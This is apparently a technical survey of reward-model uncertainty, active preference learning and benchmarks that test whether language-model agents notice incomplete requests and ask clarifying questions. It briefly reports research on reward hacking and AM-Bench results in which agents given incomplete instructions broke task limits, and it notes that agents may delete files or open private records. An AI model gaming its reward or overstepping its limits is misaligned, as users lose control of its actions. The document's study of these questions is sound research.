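Zhang and colleagues applied similar distributional models to disagreement between people. These models were better than standard reward models at distinguishing pairs of responses that people disagreed on from pairs they agreed on, scoring 0.16 higher on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

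### Uncertainty that more labels would remove

A reward model's predictions can also be uncertain because it was trained on too little data. Statisticians call this *epistemic* uncertainty, and the variation that would remain after unlimited data *aleatoric* uncertainty. To separate the two, researchers often train an *ensemble* of reward models on the same set of comparisons, varying each model's random starting point or the sample of data it uses. If the models disagree, the data are not yet enough to determine the reward.

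Suppose an ensemble has two members. For one pair of answers, they predict that A wins with probabilities of 10 and 90 per cent. For another pair, both predict 50 per cent. The average prediction is 50 per cent each time, with a total uncertainty of 1 bit. The information gain formula splits this total:

| Predictions | Total uncertainty | More data would remove | Would remain |
|---|---|---|---|
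| 10% and 90% | 1 bit | 0.53 bits | 0.47 bits |
| 50% and 50% | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit |

The judges of the second pair might be indifferent, or they might form two firmly opposed groups. The uncertainty that would remain, which textbooks often call irreducible, is irreducible only given the information the model receives. If the judges were divided and the model also received each judge's preference for detail or brevity, nearly all of that bit of uncertainty would disappear.

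*Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels* (2026) makes this separation to decide where to buy expert labels. When a pool of judges is evenly split, it counts a model that predicts the split as correct. This avoids paying for labels that would only confirm the disagreement, but it does not explore why the judges disagree.

A *Bayesian reward model* estimates epistemic uncertainty without an ensemble. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of these methods, describes a common version in which a language model turns each answer into a list of numbers, z, and the reward is a weighted sum of them. The method keeps a probability distribution over the weights, and its uncertainty about an answer's reward is √(zᵀH⁻¹z), where the matrix H records how much the two answers in each training pair differed on each number.

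When z is a single number, H is the sum of the squared differences plus a small constant. Suppose the constant is 1. If 99 pairs differ by 1, H is 100 and the uncertainty is 0.1 × |z|. If no pairs differ, H is 1 and the uncertainty is |z|, which is ten times as large. The method can therefore flag an aspect of the text that the comparisons never tested. A judge's income isn't one of the numbers in z, so it contributes nothing to this calculation.

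Ensembles have the same limitation. In the grant example, every member would learn that users reject the grant information 80 per cent of the time, and the members' agreement would look like evidence that they were right. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) separately measures disagreement within an ensemble and among human annotators, then lowers the reward when either is high. It assumes that these two measures limit how wrong the reward can be, but this assumption fails when the annotators share a preference that later users don't have.

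### Whether high uncertainty predicts errors

Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, tested ensembles on comparisons between summaries. They trained an "oracle" model on all the human judgements, treated its predictions as the truth, and checked whether an ensemble trained on fewer labels was more uncertain where its predictions were worse. The correlation between uncertainty and error rose from 0.25 with three members to 0.36 with 42, but even the higher correlation explains only about 13 per cent of the variation in error.

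They suggest this is because every member started from the same pre-trained language model. This greatly reduces the human labelling needed, but leaves the members too similar for their outputs to differ where they should.

*RewardUQ* compared four methods for estimating a reward model's uncertainty: two kinds of ensemble, a Bayesian model, and a method that randomly switches off parts of one network. No method was best across all datasets and model sizes. The choice of starting model mattered more than the choice of method, and several methods did much better if the starting model had already learned to score answers. The gains shrank as models grew, which the paper attributes to overconfidence in larger models.

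Each test pair in that comparison has one answer marked as preferred, and the main score rewards confident correct predictions and penalises confident wrong ones. A model would get no credit for correctly recognising that people disagree about a pair. The underlying statistical model also assumes that each answer has one true reward, and treats all disagreement between judges as random noise in their choices. Reward models that predict a variance do not make that assumption. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) evaluates such models on four datasets, using the proportion of annotators who chose each answer, rather than a majority vote.

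### Choosing which answers to compare

*Active preference learning* uses a model's uncertainty to choose which comparisons people should label. Gleave and Irving used several methods to select 4,096 comparisons for judges to label, and none did significantly better than random choice. One method picked the pairs whose winner the model was least sure of, and Gleave and Irving suspect that it chose many pairs on which judges were almost equally likely to prefer either option. A single-score model learns little from such labels, but asking the judges about them might reveal a missing variable.

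Results since then conflict. *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (2024) reached high performance with far fewer queries using double Thompson sampling, which draws a plausible reward model at random, takes the answer that model scores highest, and repeats the process to get a second answer for comparison. *Sample-Efficient Alignment for LLMs* (2024) also reports good results from Thompson sampling, in a language model that kept learning as feedback arrived. In *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, Zhao and Jun (2026) derive a bound on the number of labels their method needs and find that it learns from fewer labels than existing methods on real preference data.

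*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) compared many selection rules under the same conditions. For each prompt, 30 language models provided candidate answers, an ensemble estimated their scores, and a rule chose two to compare. The researchers then used the comparisons to fine-tune a language model and, separately, to train a reward model. The table shows the average gains on benchmarks scored from 0 to 1.

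| Rule for choosing the pair | Gain for the language model | Gain for the reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.046 | 0.278 |
| Greatest uncertainty about which is better | 0.016 | 0.297 |
| Double Thompson sampling | 0.023 | 0.224 |
| Greatest plausible gap in quality | 0.120 | 0.339 |

Choosing the most uncertain pairs produced a worse language model than choosing pairs at random. It produced a slightly better reward model, but the difference fell just short of the researchers' threshold for a meaningful one. Double Thompson sampling did badly because it tended to compare two strong answers, which gave the model little to learn from. Training on 5,000 to 10,000 comparisons selected by rules that favored large quality gaps produced better language models than training on 60,000 random ones. The reduction in data was smaller for reward models, which needed about 40,000 comparisons to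 match training on the complete original dataset.

The best rules therefore favour pairs in which one answer is clearly better. People probably disagree least about these pairs, so a dataset collected this way might contain even less evidence of hidden context than one made of randomly chosen pairs. The experiment couldn't test this, because a single language model made all the judgements.

Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, found negligible gains over random selection from an active method that took about 20 times as long per round. The method's main benefit was stability, since it prevented a collapse in general ability that random selection sometimes caused in one small model. They tested only one active method, on models with up to about 7 billion parameters and again with AI judges, so they can't rule out gains from other methods or for larger models.

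When uncertainty is high, each of these systems requests another verdict on which answer is better rather than asking about context. If every model in its ensemble gave the same 50/50 prediction, a system could instead ask one judge the same question again, or ask two judges who disagreed what each had in mind. Peng and colleagues asked people which features had mattered to their choice, but they asked everyone and didn't use uncertainty to decide when to ask.

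### Adding context to the reward model

A *context-aware preference model* scores an answer using the prompt, the answer itself and a description of the context. For the divided judges, it could learn that A scores 3 and B scores 0 when the description is "wants detail", and the reverse when it is "wants brevity". It would then assign a probability of about 95 per cent to each group's choice, whereas the ordinary reward model assigns 50 per cent.

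*Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models* (2024) uses written user profiles as one form of context. One profile, inferred from the person's own selections, describes someone who wants precise, direct answers without "unnecessary fluff" and values technical accuracy over creativity. Such a profile supplies information that the prompt lacks, but someone has to know that it is relevant and obtain it. The model can use the answer to a question such as "Short or detailed?", but that does not mean it will realise that it should ask.

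Researchers can also look for unstated criteria in data they already have. Findeis et al. (2025), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, turn a set of comparisons into a short list of written principles, which people can inspect for bias. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, find the criteria in three steps:

1. They represent the difference between the two answers in each pair as a list of numbers, and train a network to describe it with 32 features, of which only about four are active for a typical pair.
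2. A language model reads pairs in which a feature is strong and describes it in words, such as "uses emojis". The researchers discard descriptions that don't match the feature on new pairs.
3. They estimate how much each feature changes an answer's chance of winning, after allowing for length.

Across seven datasets, these features captured on average 67 per cent of a full reward model's improvement over chance. They also revealed preferences that conflict between datasets. In HH-RLHF, answers that went along with violent or illegal requests were 14 percentage points less likely to win, while in LMArena, a dataset of votes by chatbot users, refusing a request lowered an answer's chances by 31 points. Developers who combine the two without recording where each comparison came from create new hidden context. Relabelling the harmful LMArena examples raised a safety score by 37 per cent with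 no loss of general performance.

The method can find a criterion that nobody had listed in advance, provided it appears in the answers' text. To check its findings, the researchers used 5,000 comparisons whose judges had written their reasons. A language model matched the judge's reason to at least one active feature in 60.4 per cent of cases, compared with 33.3 per cent for random inactive features.

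### Questions that stored comparisons can't answer

Movva and colleagues distinguish the preferences that judges express from those a dataset can measure, which depend on how its answers were generated. If both answers in every pair reflect secular values, no analysis can reveal whether the judges would have preferred traditional ones. Two of their datasets, PRISM and Community Alignment, gave people the same instruction to start conversations about values. PRISM took answers from 21 different language models, and these differed mainly in style and in whether they engaged with the topic. Community Alignment asked one model for four answers with diverse values, and these differed more in substance.

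Stored data can reveal a lasting personal taste only if the records identify the judge. Someone who picks the shorter answer in 30 different pairs probably likes brevity, even though they judged each pair only once. Movva and colleagues used this kind of evidence to learn separate weights for individual annotators, which improved predictions of their other choices. Even records that identify the judge can't show what that person wanted on a particular occasion unless someone wrote it down.

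A recovered feature also describes how the chosen answers differ, but not why people chose them. In Community Alignment, emphasising sustainability lowered an answer's chance of winning by 34 points. The judges may have opposed the idea, or they may have expected eco-friendly options to cost more. A single follow-up question at the time could have distinguished these reasons. Similarly, about 40 per cent of the judges' written explanations went unmatched. The method may have missed the real criterion, the judge may have misdescribed it, or the note may have been too short to match, and it is now too late to ask.

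Preference comparisons can teach a language model not to ask clarifying questions. In HH-RLHF, giving direct advice instead of asking a clarifying question raised a response's chance of being preferred by 7 percentage points. The judges chose before anyone had answered the question, so they couldn't take into account the better advice it might have led to. Zhang and colleagues found a similar bias in evaluations judged by a language model, which gave systems lower scores for asking users to clarify an underspecified prompt.

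## Language experiments on noticing that a request is incomplete

A system that decides for itself whether to ask a clarifying question has to estimate beforehand how much the answer would help and weigh that against the trouble of answering. The judges for the HH-RLHF dataset never saw how much such answers helped.

### When a question is worth its cost

The *value of information* is how much better a system expects to do after hearing an answer than by acting at once. Suppose a user tells an assistant to book a restaurant table for Friday but doesn't say whether they mean lunch or dinner. The right booking is worth 10 to them, and answering a question costs them 1. If the assistant asks, it books the right meal, so asking is worth 10 − 1 = 9. If it doesn't ask, it books dinner, the likelier meaning:

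| Chance that the user means dinner | Value of a wrong booking | Value of booking dinner at once | Value of asking first | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0 | 7 | 9 | Ask |
| 95% | 0 | 9.5 | 9 | Book |
| 95% | −20 | 8.5 | 9 | Ask |

At 95 per cent confidence, the question isn't worth the interruption unless a wrong booking would do real harm. Asking what the user is celebrating would carry a penalty of 1 and gain nothing, because the answer wouldn't change the booking. Scoring questions by information gain, by contrast, would reward any question whose answer reduces uncertainty, even if the system would then do the same thing.

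Rao and Daumé (2018), in *Learning to Ask Good Questions*, applied this idea to technical help forums. They score a question by

value = sum over answers of P(answer) × usefulness of the post with that answer added.

The formula leaves out the burden of asking and the value of the post as it stands. Neither affects which question ranks first if all questions are equally burdensome, but a system that also had to decide whether to ask would need both. In the paper's example, someone wants help with a setting on the Ubuntu operating system. "What version of Ubuntu do you have?" is a good question. Asking for the make of the user's wifi card wouldn't help anyone solve the problem. Asking whether they run one exact version on one exact type of processor is also poor, because the likely reply is "no".

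Given a post, the system finds the ten most similar posts in a collection of about 77,000. Its candidate questions are those people asked about the ten posts, and its candidate answers are the details the posters added in response. One neural network estimates how likely each question is to bring each answer, and another estimates how much each answer would improve the post.

Ten experts judged the candidate questions for 500 posts, with two experts assigned to each post. The system's first choice matched a question that at least one expert had called the best for 27.7 per cent of posts. The figure was 17.5 per cent for random choice and 25.2 per cent for a similar network that did not estimate the answers separately. When the researchers removed each post's original question from the candidates, the networks did about equally well. The two experts rarely agreed on the best question, but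 each usually accepted the other's choice as valid, so a post often has several good questions.

Someone had already asked a question about every post in the collection, so the experiment tests how well the system chooses a question, not whether it notices that one is needed. The system can raise something the author never mentioned by borrowing questions from similar posts, but only if someone else noticed the same gap there.

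### Comparing several readings of a request

*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (Matsnev, 2026) describes *input clarification ensembling*, in which a language model writes several clarified versions of a request and compares the results. Suppose it writes a lunch version and a dinner version of the restaurant request, and is certain what to book under each. Its average prediction is 50/50, which is 1 bit of uncertainty, and the user could remove all of it by naming the meal. If the model were equally unsure under both versions, because it couldn't tell which restaurant the user meant, naming the meal wouldn't reduce its uncertainty.

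This is the same split that researchers use for ensembles of reward models, and it has a similar weakness. If every version the model writes assumes dinner, the versions agree and the model doesn't ask. The method also takes a lot of computation for an agent that works in many steps. With ten versions at each of 20 steps, the agent needs 200 calls to the model instead of 20.

### Asking the model to rate the request

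Matsnev tests a cheaper approach, which needs only a change to the agent's instructions. Agents can report a confidence score at each step, but a low score is ambiguous, much like a low β. The agent may doubt its next action because the shop sells many similar shirts, or it may doubt the request because the user never gave a size. Only the second problem calls for a question to the user. Matsnev's prompt separates the two:

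1. The agent reasons about the task, then rates its uncertainty about the request and explains the rating. A rating of 0 means that the request settles every detail. At 0.5, it leaves open a choice on which the user probably has a preference, and at 1, critical details are missing.
2. The agent chooses an action. If the rating is 0.5 or higher, the action must be a request for clarification.
3. The agent rates its confidence in the action. Both ratings stay in its history, so it can take them into account at later steps.

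The tests use altered versions of the benchmarks WebShop, where an agent shops in a simulated online store, and ALFWorld, where it does household tasks in a text simulation. In half the tasks, Matsnev removed details such as a product's colour, or replaced an object or its destination with a vague word, as in "put a mug somewhere". An agent that requested clarification on one of these tasks received the full original request. It didn't have to write a question, so the tests measure only whether it notices that a request is incomplete.

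The main score, *F1*, combines two measures. *Precision* is the share of the agent's clarification requests that concerned incomplete tasks, and *recall* is the share of incomplete tasks on which it asked:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Each agent attempted 100 tasks per benchmark. The table compares Matsnev's prompt with one that asks for a single confidence score.

| Model | WebShop, one score | WebShop, separate scores | ALFWorld, one score | ALFWorld, separate scores |
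|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.37 | 0.64 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2-exp | 0.12 | 0.61 | 0.77 | 0.72 |
| GLM-4.7 | 0.41 | 0.76 | 0.09 | 0.67 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 0.07 | 0.51 | 0.43 | 0.64 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.17 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.72 |
| Average | 0.18 | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.68 |

The improvement is large but starts from very low scores. An agent that asked on every task would have 50 per cent precision and 100 per cent recall, giving an F1 of 0.67. On WebShop, only GLM-4.7 beat that. Averaged over the five models, the agents decided correctly whether to ask 49 per cent of the time on WebShop, no better than chance, and 68 per cent of the time on ALFWorld. F1 understates the performance of some of the more careful agents. GPT-5.1, for example, asked on only 48 per cent of the incomplete ALFWorld tasks, but 94 per cent of its requests were justified.

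On WebShop, GPT-OSS-120B asked about complete requests far more often than about incomplete ones. A request that lists several exact attributes is harder to match to a product, so the agent may have asked because it had trouble finding one. If so, its uncertainty about what the user wanted was still mixed with its uncertainty about how to find a matching product.

The separate rating may not explain all of the improvement either. Matsnev's prompt also tells the agent to be meticulous and to consider whether a real user would truly be happy with any valid option. The prompt with one score only tells the agent to seek clarification if the goal is ambiguous. A fairer comparison would give both agents the same advice.

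Getting better at noticing incomplete requests also did not help agents complete more tasks, even though asking at the right time gave them the full request. On the altered WebShop, agents succeeded about 10 per cent of the time with either prompt, and on the altered ALFWorld their success rate fell from 41 to 37 per cent with the new prompt. Matsnev found that agents using the new prompt sometimes reasoned so much about whether the request was complete that they gave little thought to the next action.

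### Training on what happens after the question

Another approach is to change how developers score questions in training. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, let the conversation continue before judging it. They used real Google searches for which annotators had recorded several acceptable answers, often because the search was ambiguous. The method treats each answer as what a different user wanted:

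1. The model proposes six clarifying questions and one direct answer.
2. A simulated user replies to each question according to the answer that user wants.
3. The model reads the reply and gives its final answer.
4. Each question's score is the share of users who end up with the right answer. The direct answer gets a score in the same way and wins any tie, which discourages needless questions.
5. Training makes the higher-scoring responses more likely.

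If a search has four possible meanings, a direct answer can satisfy one user in four, while a question that distinguishes all four can satisfy everyone. The researchers tested three small models on 1,960 searches. F1 here measures how well the final answers matched the expected ones, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Behaviour and training | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers at once | 21.1 | 24.8 | 21.1 |
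| Always asks, trained on example questions | 25.9 | 31.5 | 28.8 |
| Always asks, further trained with an ordinary reward model | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
| Always asks, further trained on outcomes | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |

The ordinary reward model, which scores a question without using the conversation that follows, gave mixed results. Training on outcomes helped all three models, which supports the idea that language models ask so few questions partly because their replies are scored one at a time.

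Zhang and colleagues also compared two sources of example questions. One set distinguished between meanings that human annotators had found, and the other between different answers that Llama 2 gave when sampled repeatedly. Llama 2 learned more from the set based on its own answers, with an F1 of 28.3 compared with 25.9 for the human set. The difference was small for the other two models. What is ambiguous to a model may therefore differ from what is ambiguous to people, and sampling the model's answers can help to find it.

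Learning when to ask was much harder than learning what to ask. The researchers trained a version of Llama 2 that could either ask or answer, and it asked on 56 per cent of searches. Its choices matched the human labels for ambiguity 53.7 per cent of the time, compared with 52.1 per cent for a system that asked just as often but at random. A separate classifier trained to predict when to ask reached 59.0 per cent but led to slightly worse final answers. One reason may be that asking about an ambiguous search doesn't help if the model still can't answer correctly after the reply.

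Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, extend the idea to longer conversations. For each possible response, a language model playing the user continues the conversation for a few turns. The response then receives the average of

reward = task success − min(λ × tokens, 1) + interactivity.

*Tokens* are the pieces of text that the user reads and writes, and λ sets the penalty for each one. Another language model rates interactivity from 0 to 1. Suppose λ is 0.1 per thousand tokens. A model that drafts a whole article at once might get 0.4 for success, lose 0.3 for 3,000 tokens and get 0.3 for interactivity, which totals 0.4. If it first asks what tone the user wants, it might write a better draft and get 0.6 for success, lose only 0.2 for 2,000 tokens and get 0.7 for interactivity, which totals 1.1.

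These numbers are invented, but they also illustrate a risk. A pointless question that left success at 0.4 and added 500 tokens would still score 0.75 if it raised interactivity to 0.7, which is higher than the direct draft's score. The length penalty discourages such questions only if it outweighs the reward for interactivity.

An 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained this way did better on all three simulated tasks than the same model with a prompt that encouraged questions. The trained model's code passed 13.0 per cent of tests, compared with 11.0 per cent for the prompted model, and it solved 16.5 per cent of hard mathematics problems, compared with 12.5 per cent. Wu and colleagues observed that the prompted model sometimes asked for clarification it didn't need. But they measured the results of whole conversations, so the scores don't show whether the trained model had learned to ask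 only when something was missing.

### Solving a problem and knowing what is missing

A model might fail to ask because it can't do the task in the first place. To separate the two abilities, Li, Kim and Wang (2025), in *QuestBench*, took solvable problems and removed one fact that the solution needs. One of their examples says that Janet had some eggs and ate one, and asks how many she has now. The equation is

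eggs now = eggs at first − eggs eaten.

The problem gives the last number, so the only useful question is how many eggs Janet had at first. The model picks its question from a list instead of writing one. The correct question must be about a fact that the model can't already work out and that is enough by itself to determine the answer.

The benchmark has four parts: school mathematics in words, the same kind of mathematics as equations, logic puzzles about a person called Alice, and planning problems in which a robot hand stacks blocks. Some planning problems need no question, and the model can say so. These are the scores of four models that received no worked examples:

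| Model | Logic | Planning | Mathematics in equations | Mathematics in words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 49.9% | 42.3% | 98.0% | 91.3% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 37.4% | 47.3% | 96.7% | 84.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30.1% | 7.5% | 94.7% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 27.4% | 24.5% | 96.7% | 86.8% |

The mathematics problems are easier partly because they offer an average of 3.5 options, compared with about 38 for logic and 46 for planning. Even so, a simple search program that works backwards from the goal for up to ten steps finds the right question in 99.8 per cent of the logic problems and 93.9 per cent of the planning ones. All four models date from 2024 or early 2025, so their scores don't show what newer models can do.

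The researchers then put the missing fact back and checked which problems each model could solve. Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking solved a completed version of all 1,150 logic problems, although it had chosen the right question for only 37 per cent of them. This check was lenient, because many problems had several completed versions, each with a true-or-false answer, and the model needed to get only one right. On planning, counting only the problems the model could solve raised its score from 47 to 54 per cent. Models that were better at solving a problem also tended to be better at finding what was missing from it, but the correlations were modest, between 0.22 and 0.40.

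In a further test, Li and colleagues mixed complete and incomplete problems and told the models to answer "not sure" when a fact was missing. About 42 per cent of the planning problems were incomplete, but GPT-4o gave that answer on only 0.7 per cent and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 4.6 per cent. The ability to detect that something was missing correlated only weakly with the ability to identify it (about 0.1 for logic and planning, and under 0.3 for mathematics), so testing one is a poor substitute for testing the other.

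The second ability is easier to exercise in QuestBench than in a conversation, because the right question is already on the list. A model that can pick out the question about Janet's eggs might never produce it unprompted. The model is in a similar position to a robot that already has a feature for everything that matters and only has to find out which one it is uncertain about.

### Noticing a gap and closing it

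In *A Tri-Agent Framework for Evaluating and Aligning Question Clarification Capabilities*, Zhao, Pandey and Misra (2025) have a model write its own questions, and they score the steps separately. One agent receives a vague business query, such as "What is the forecast?", and asks questions until it can state exactly what the user wants. A second agent plays the user, who has a precise query in mind and sometimes gives evasive or irrelevant replies. A third agent reads the whole conversation and scores it.

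Over 200 conversations, the first agent correctly judged whether the query needed clarification 92 per cent of the time. It scored 4.48 out of 5 for the relevance of its questions but 4.15 for covering everything that was missing, and it ended with the right query in 87 per cent of cases. In some failures it stopped too early. When it asked which month the forecast should cover, it accepted the reply "the upcoming summer month", which could mean June, July or August. In other failures, the user said "all products" and the agent forgot that it still needed a date. An agent can notice the original gap and ask a sensible question about it, then overlook a new gap in the reply.

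The 92 per cent is hard to interpret, because the researchers made most of the vague queries by deleting details from precise ones, and an agent that always asked would do well on such a set. All three agents used the same model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the judge may miss the same things as the first agent. One researcher scored 50 of the conversations by hand, for completeness only, and those scores correlated closely with the judge's (0.87).

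### Planted gaps and cooperative users

In most of these experiments, the researchers made requests incomplete by deleting information, which can leave unnatural wording. Few people would tell a household robot to "put a mug somewhere". Someone who forgets a detail is more likely to say "put the mug in the cupboard" without realising that there are two mugs. A model trained on requests with deleted information could learn to react to words like "somewhere" and still miss the second mug. Matsnev's agents had no such training, but the vague wording may be one reason they noticed more gaps in ALFWorld than in WebShop, where the shortened requests read like ordinary ones. Zhang and colleagues used searches that were ambiguous without any deletions, and the model's decisions about when to ask were barely better than chance on those searches.

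Users also may not care about a detail that was deleted from a request. Some shoppers who ask for a shirt without naming a colour would be happy with any colour, but Matsnev's scoring counts every such request as incomplete. Similarly, a request counted as "complete" may still lack details that the benchmark doesn't check.

Simulated users make the rest of the task easier. Zhang and colleagues used GPT-4 as the user in their tests, and they showed it the expected answer before it replied to the clarifying question. They threw out any reply that contained the answer, but a reply could still hint at it. Such hints may help explain why asking improved results even on searches with only one meaning. A real person who searches for a fact usually doesn't know the answer, so they can't hint at it when they explain what they meant.

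### Questions about things people had not considered

Simulated users also know everything they want from the start, whereas real people often work it out while answering questions. Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, studied this with 388 people and three topics: which online articles they would like to read, when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, and what a valid email address looks like. Some participants wrote a description of their preferences. Others spent five minutes answering GPT-4, which asked open questions or yes-or-no questions, or made up borderline cases for them to judge. For articles, two further groups labelled existing examples.

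Everyone then judged a set of new cases, and GPT-4 used what each person had written to predict their judgements. The score was the probability it gave to the person's actual answer, so a prediction of 80 per cent "yes" scored 0.8 if the person said yes and 0.2 if they said no. GPT-4's questions led to better predictions than people's own descriptions in most comparisons, although not all the differences were statistically significant. People found answering the questions no more demanding than writing a description, and often less demanding.

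Several results suggest that people leave out things they care about without knowing it. One participant wrote that an email address should end in ".com" or "co.uk", then accepted one that ended in ".edu". GPT-4's predictions for email addresses were slightly worse when it had people's own descriptions than when it knew nothing about those people. People who described their taste in articles initially rated how well they had covered it at 5.3 out of 7 on average, then lowered this to 3.9 after seeing the test cases. For the moral question, the average fell from 5.4 to 4.8.

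Li and colleagues also asked people how much the chatbot had raised aspects of their preferences that they "hadn't previously considered". Ratings were higher for the bread and email tasks than for articles, probably because the first two have more borderline cases. A question about something new could create a preference instead of revealing one. To check for this, the researchers compared the final judgements of people who had answered GPT-4's questions with those of people who had only written a description, and found no clear difference.

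This is some of the best evidence that a language model's question can bring up a consideration the person had not thought to state. But it rests partly on people's own ratings, and the researchers didn't check which new considerations later changed a prediction. They also told GPT-4 to keep asking questions for the full five minutes, so it never had to notice that a description was incomplete or decide that it knew enough.

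The researchers repeated the experiment with GPT-4 also playing the participants. The results matched those from real people for articles and email addresses but not for the moral question, where a simulated user with a one-line ethical code poorly represented a person working out what they think.

Wu and colleagues later tested their trained model in a study where 201 online workers wrote documents with an AI assistant. Compared with ordinary models, the trained one raised satisfaction by 17.6 per cent and cut the time people spent by 10.4 per cent. Participants commented that the ordinary models passively agreed with them, while the trained one offered insightful questions and suggestions. The study didn't separate questions that brought up something new from questions that asked for a detail the writer already had in mind.

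## Agent benchmarks that remove information from a task

A software agent that guesses wrong can do more harm than a chat assistant that writes a poor draft, because the agent may delete files or open private records before anyone sees the mistake. In 2026, several research groups tested how these agents behave when their instructions leave something out.

The research groups used much the same design. They took a task whose result a program can check, removed part of the instructions or made it vague, and ran the agent in the original software environment. The agent could usually do the task with full instructions, so most of any drop in performance comes from the missing information. The groups recorded whether the agent finished the intended task, and some also recorded whether it stayed within the intended limits and whether it asked for help.

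### Six ways to spoil a request

For AM-Bench, Huang and colleagues adapted 48 tasks, such as setting permissions on a shared directory, transcribing audio and reporting on web traffic. Each task has a complete version and six altered ones, in which the goal, the context (the facts needed to do the work) or the constraints are either ambiguous or missing. In a sales-report task, the complete request identifies the authoritative data source and explains how to submit the result. The version with ambiguous context refers to the data source only as "available task sources", and the version with missing context also leaves out how to submit the result.

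The researchers tested five models in four harnesses. A *harness* is the software that gives a language model context and tools and runs its actions. They ran every combination three times, for a total of 48 × 7 × 5 × 4 × 3 = 20,160 runs.

After each run, a program checked for *completion*, meaning that the agent produced the required files and took the required steps, and *compliance*, meaning that it stayed within the task's limits. *Success* required both. The program always judged the run against the complete version of the task, even when the agent had never seen the rule it broke.

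| Version of the task | Completion | Compliance | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% |
| Goal ambiguous | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% |
| Context ambiguous | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% |
| Constraint ambiguous | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% |
| Constraint missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% |

Averaged over the ambiguous and missing versions, unclear goals cut completion by 57.2 percentage points and unclear context cut it by 51.3. Unclear constraints cut completion by only 2.1 points but cut compliance by 73.0. Agents used the most text when context was unclear, about 62 per cent more per run than on complete tasks, probably because they had to find and compare possible sources.

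Some of this pattern comes from how the tasks are scored. An agent that receives no goal and writes a sensible summary still fails if the hidden goal was a line count, and an agent can obey a deleted rule only by luck. The scoring doesn't affect how often agents ask for clarification, so that is better evidence of whether they notice missing information.

### Which gaps led to a question

A run counted as asking if the agent explicitly requested information or permission that it needed for the task. GPT-5.5 labelled the runs, and the researchers checked its labels. Nobody answered the requests, so Huang and colleagues estimated what answers would have been worth. They replaced the result of each run that asked with the average result of the same model and harness on the complete version of the task:

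estimated success = average of (1 − C) × J + C × F

C is 1 if the agent asked and 0 if it didn't. J is 1 if the run succeeded and 0 if it failed. F is the share of the three matching complete runs that succeeded.

| Version of the task | Runs that asked | Observed success | Estimated success with answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal ambiguous | 13.2% | 25.0% | 31.6% |
| Goal missing | 31.8% | 12.5% | 36.6% |
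| Context ambiguous | 11.7% | 27.8% | 34.4% |
| Context missing | 15.6% | 19.4% | 29.1% |
| Constraint ambiguous | 5.8% | 33.7% | 36.8% |
| Constraint missing | 4.9% | 0.0% | 3.2% |

When the goal was missing, the replacement raised success among the runs that asked by about 75.5 points. Those runs were 31.8 per cent of the total, so overall success rose by 0.318 × 75.5 ≈ 24 points. When a constraint was missing, success among the runs that asked rose nearly as much, by 64.8 points, but only 4.9 per cent of runs asked, so overall success rose by about 3 points. The overall gain was smaller for constraints mostly because agents rarely asked about them.

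The estimate is probably optimistic, because it assumes that the user would supply all the missing information and that the agent would then work as well as if it had known from the start. It also ignores any violation the agent committed before it asked. Since no agent received a reply, AM-Bench tests whether agents notice that information is missing and ask for it, but not whether they can use the answer.

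These rates plausibly mean that agents notice missing information when it blocks their work. An agent with no goal soon has to decide what to produce and has no basis for deciding, while an agent that hasn't been told a file is forbidden can open it and finish the job without running into a problem. This is an interpretation, because the experiment recorded when agents asked but not why. Being stuck also doesn't always make an agent ask. Of 141 runs of GLM-5.3 in the Codex harness with the goal missing, 112 broke no rule but left the task unfinished. The agent asked for clarification in 55 of those, and stopped or ran out of time without asking in the other 57.

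### What agents recover by asking

If that reading is right, agents should ask about a missing constraint when they can't produce a proper result without it. *LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) provides a test, because most of its constraints are thresholds, filters or methods. An agent asked to list the "top customers", for example, isn't told whether to rank them by revenue or by number of orders.

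They began with tasks from three existing benchmarks: MCP-Atlas, in which agents use online tools, TheAgentCompany, which simulates office work, and SWE-Bench Pro, which consists of repairs to real code. A language model divided each request into pieces of information and gave each piece two ratings of 0, 0.5 or 1. One rating was how badly the task would fail without the piece, and the other was how easily an agent could guess it. The priority for removal was

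priority = importance × (1 − guessability).

The name of a required output file might score 1 × (1 − 0) = 1. An input file the agent could find by listing a folder would score 1 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.5.

After removing one or two pieces of information from a request, the researchers ran agents on the result to see whether the gap mattered. They called the gap *outcome-critical* if every run failed, *divergent* if results varied, and *benign* if agents reliably filled it in by themselves. They discarded altered requests that had turned into a different but complete task. For instance, deleting the age range from "find me all users between the age of 18-34" leaves a clear request for all users.

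The final set has 285 altered tasks. In one condition, agents could question a simulated user, a language model that was given the original request and answered only questions about the removed information. The table shows the share of tasks that agents solved at least once in three tries, averaged over the models.

| Benchmark | Complete request | Information removed, no questions | Information removed, questions allowed |
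|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Atlas | 96% | 44% | 73% |
| TheAgentCompany | 66% | 30% | 37% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 91% | 73% | 79% |

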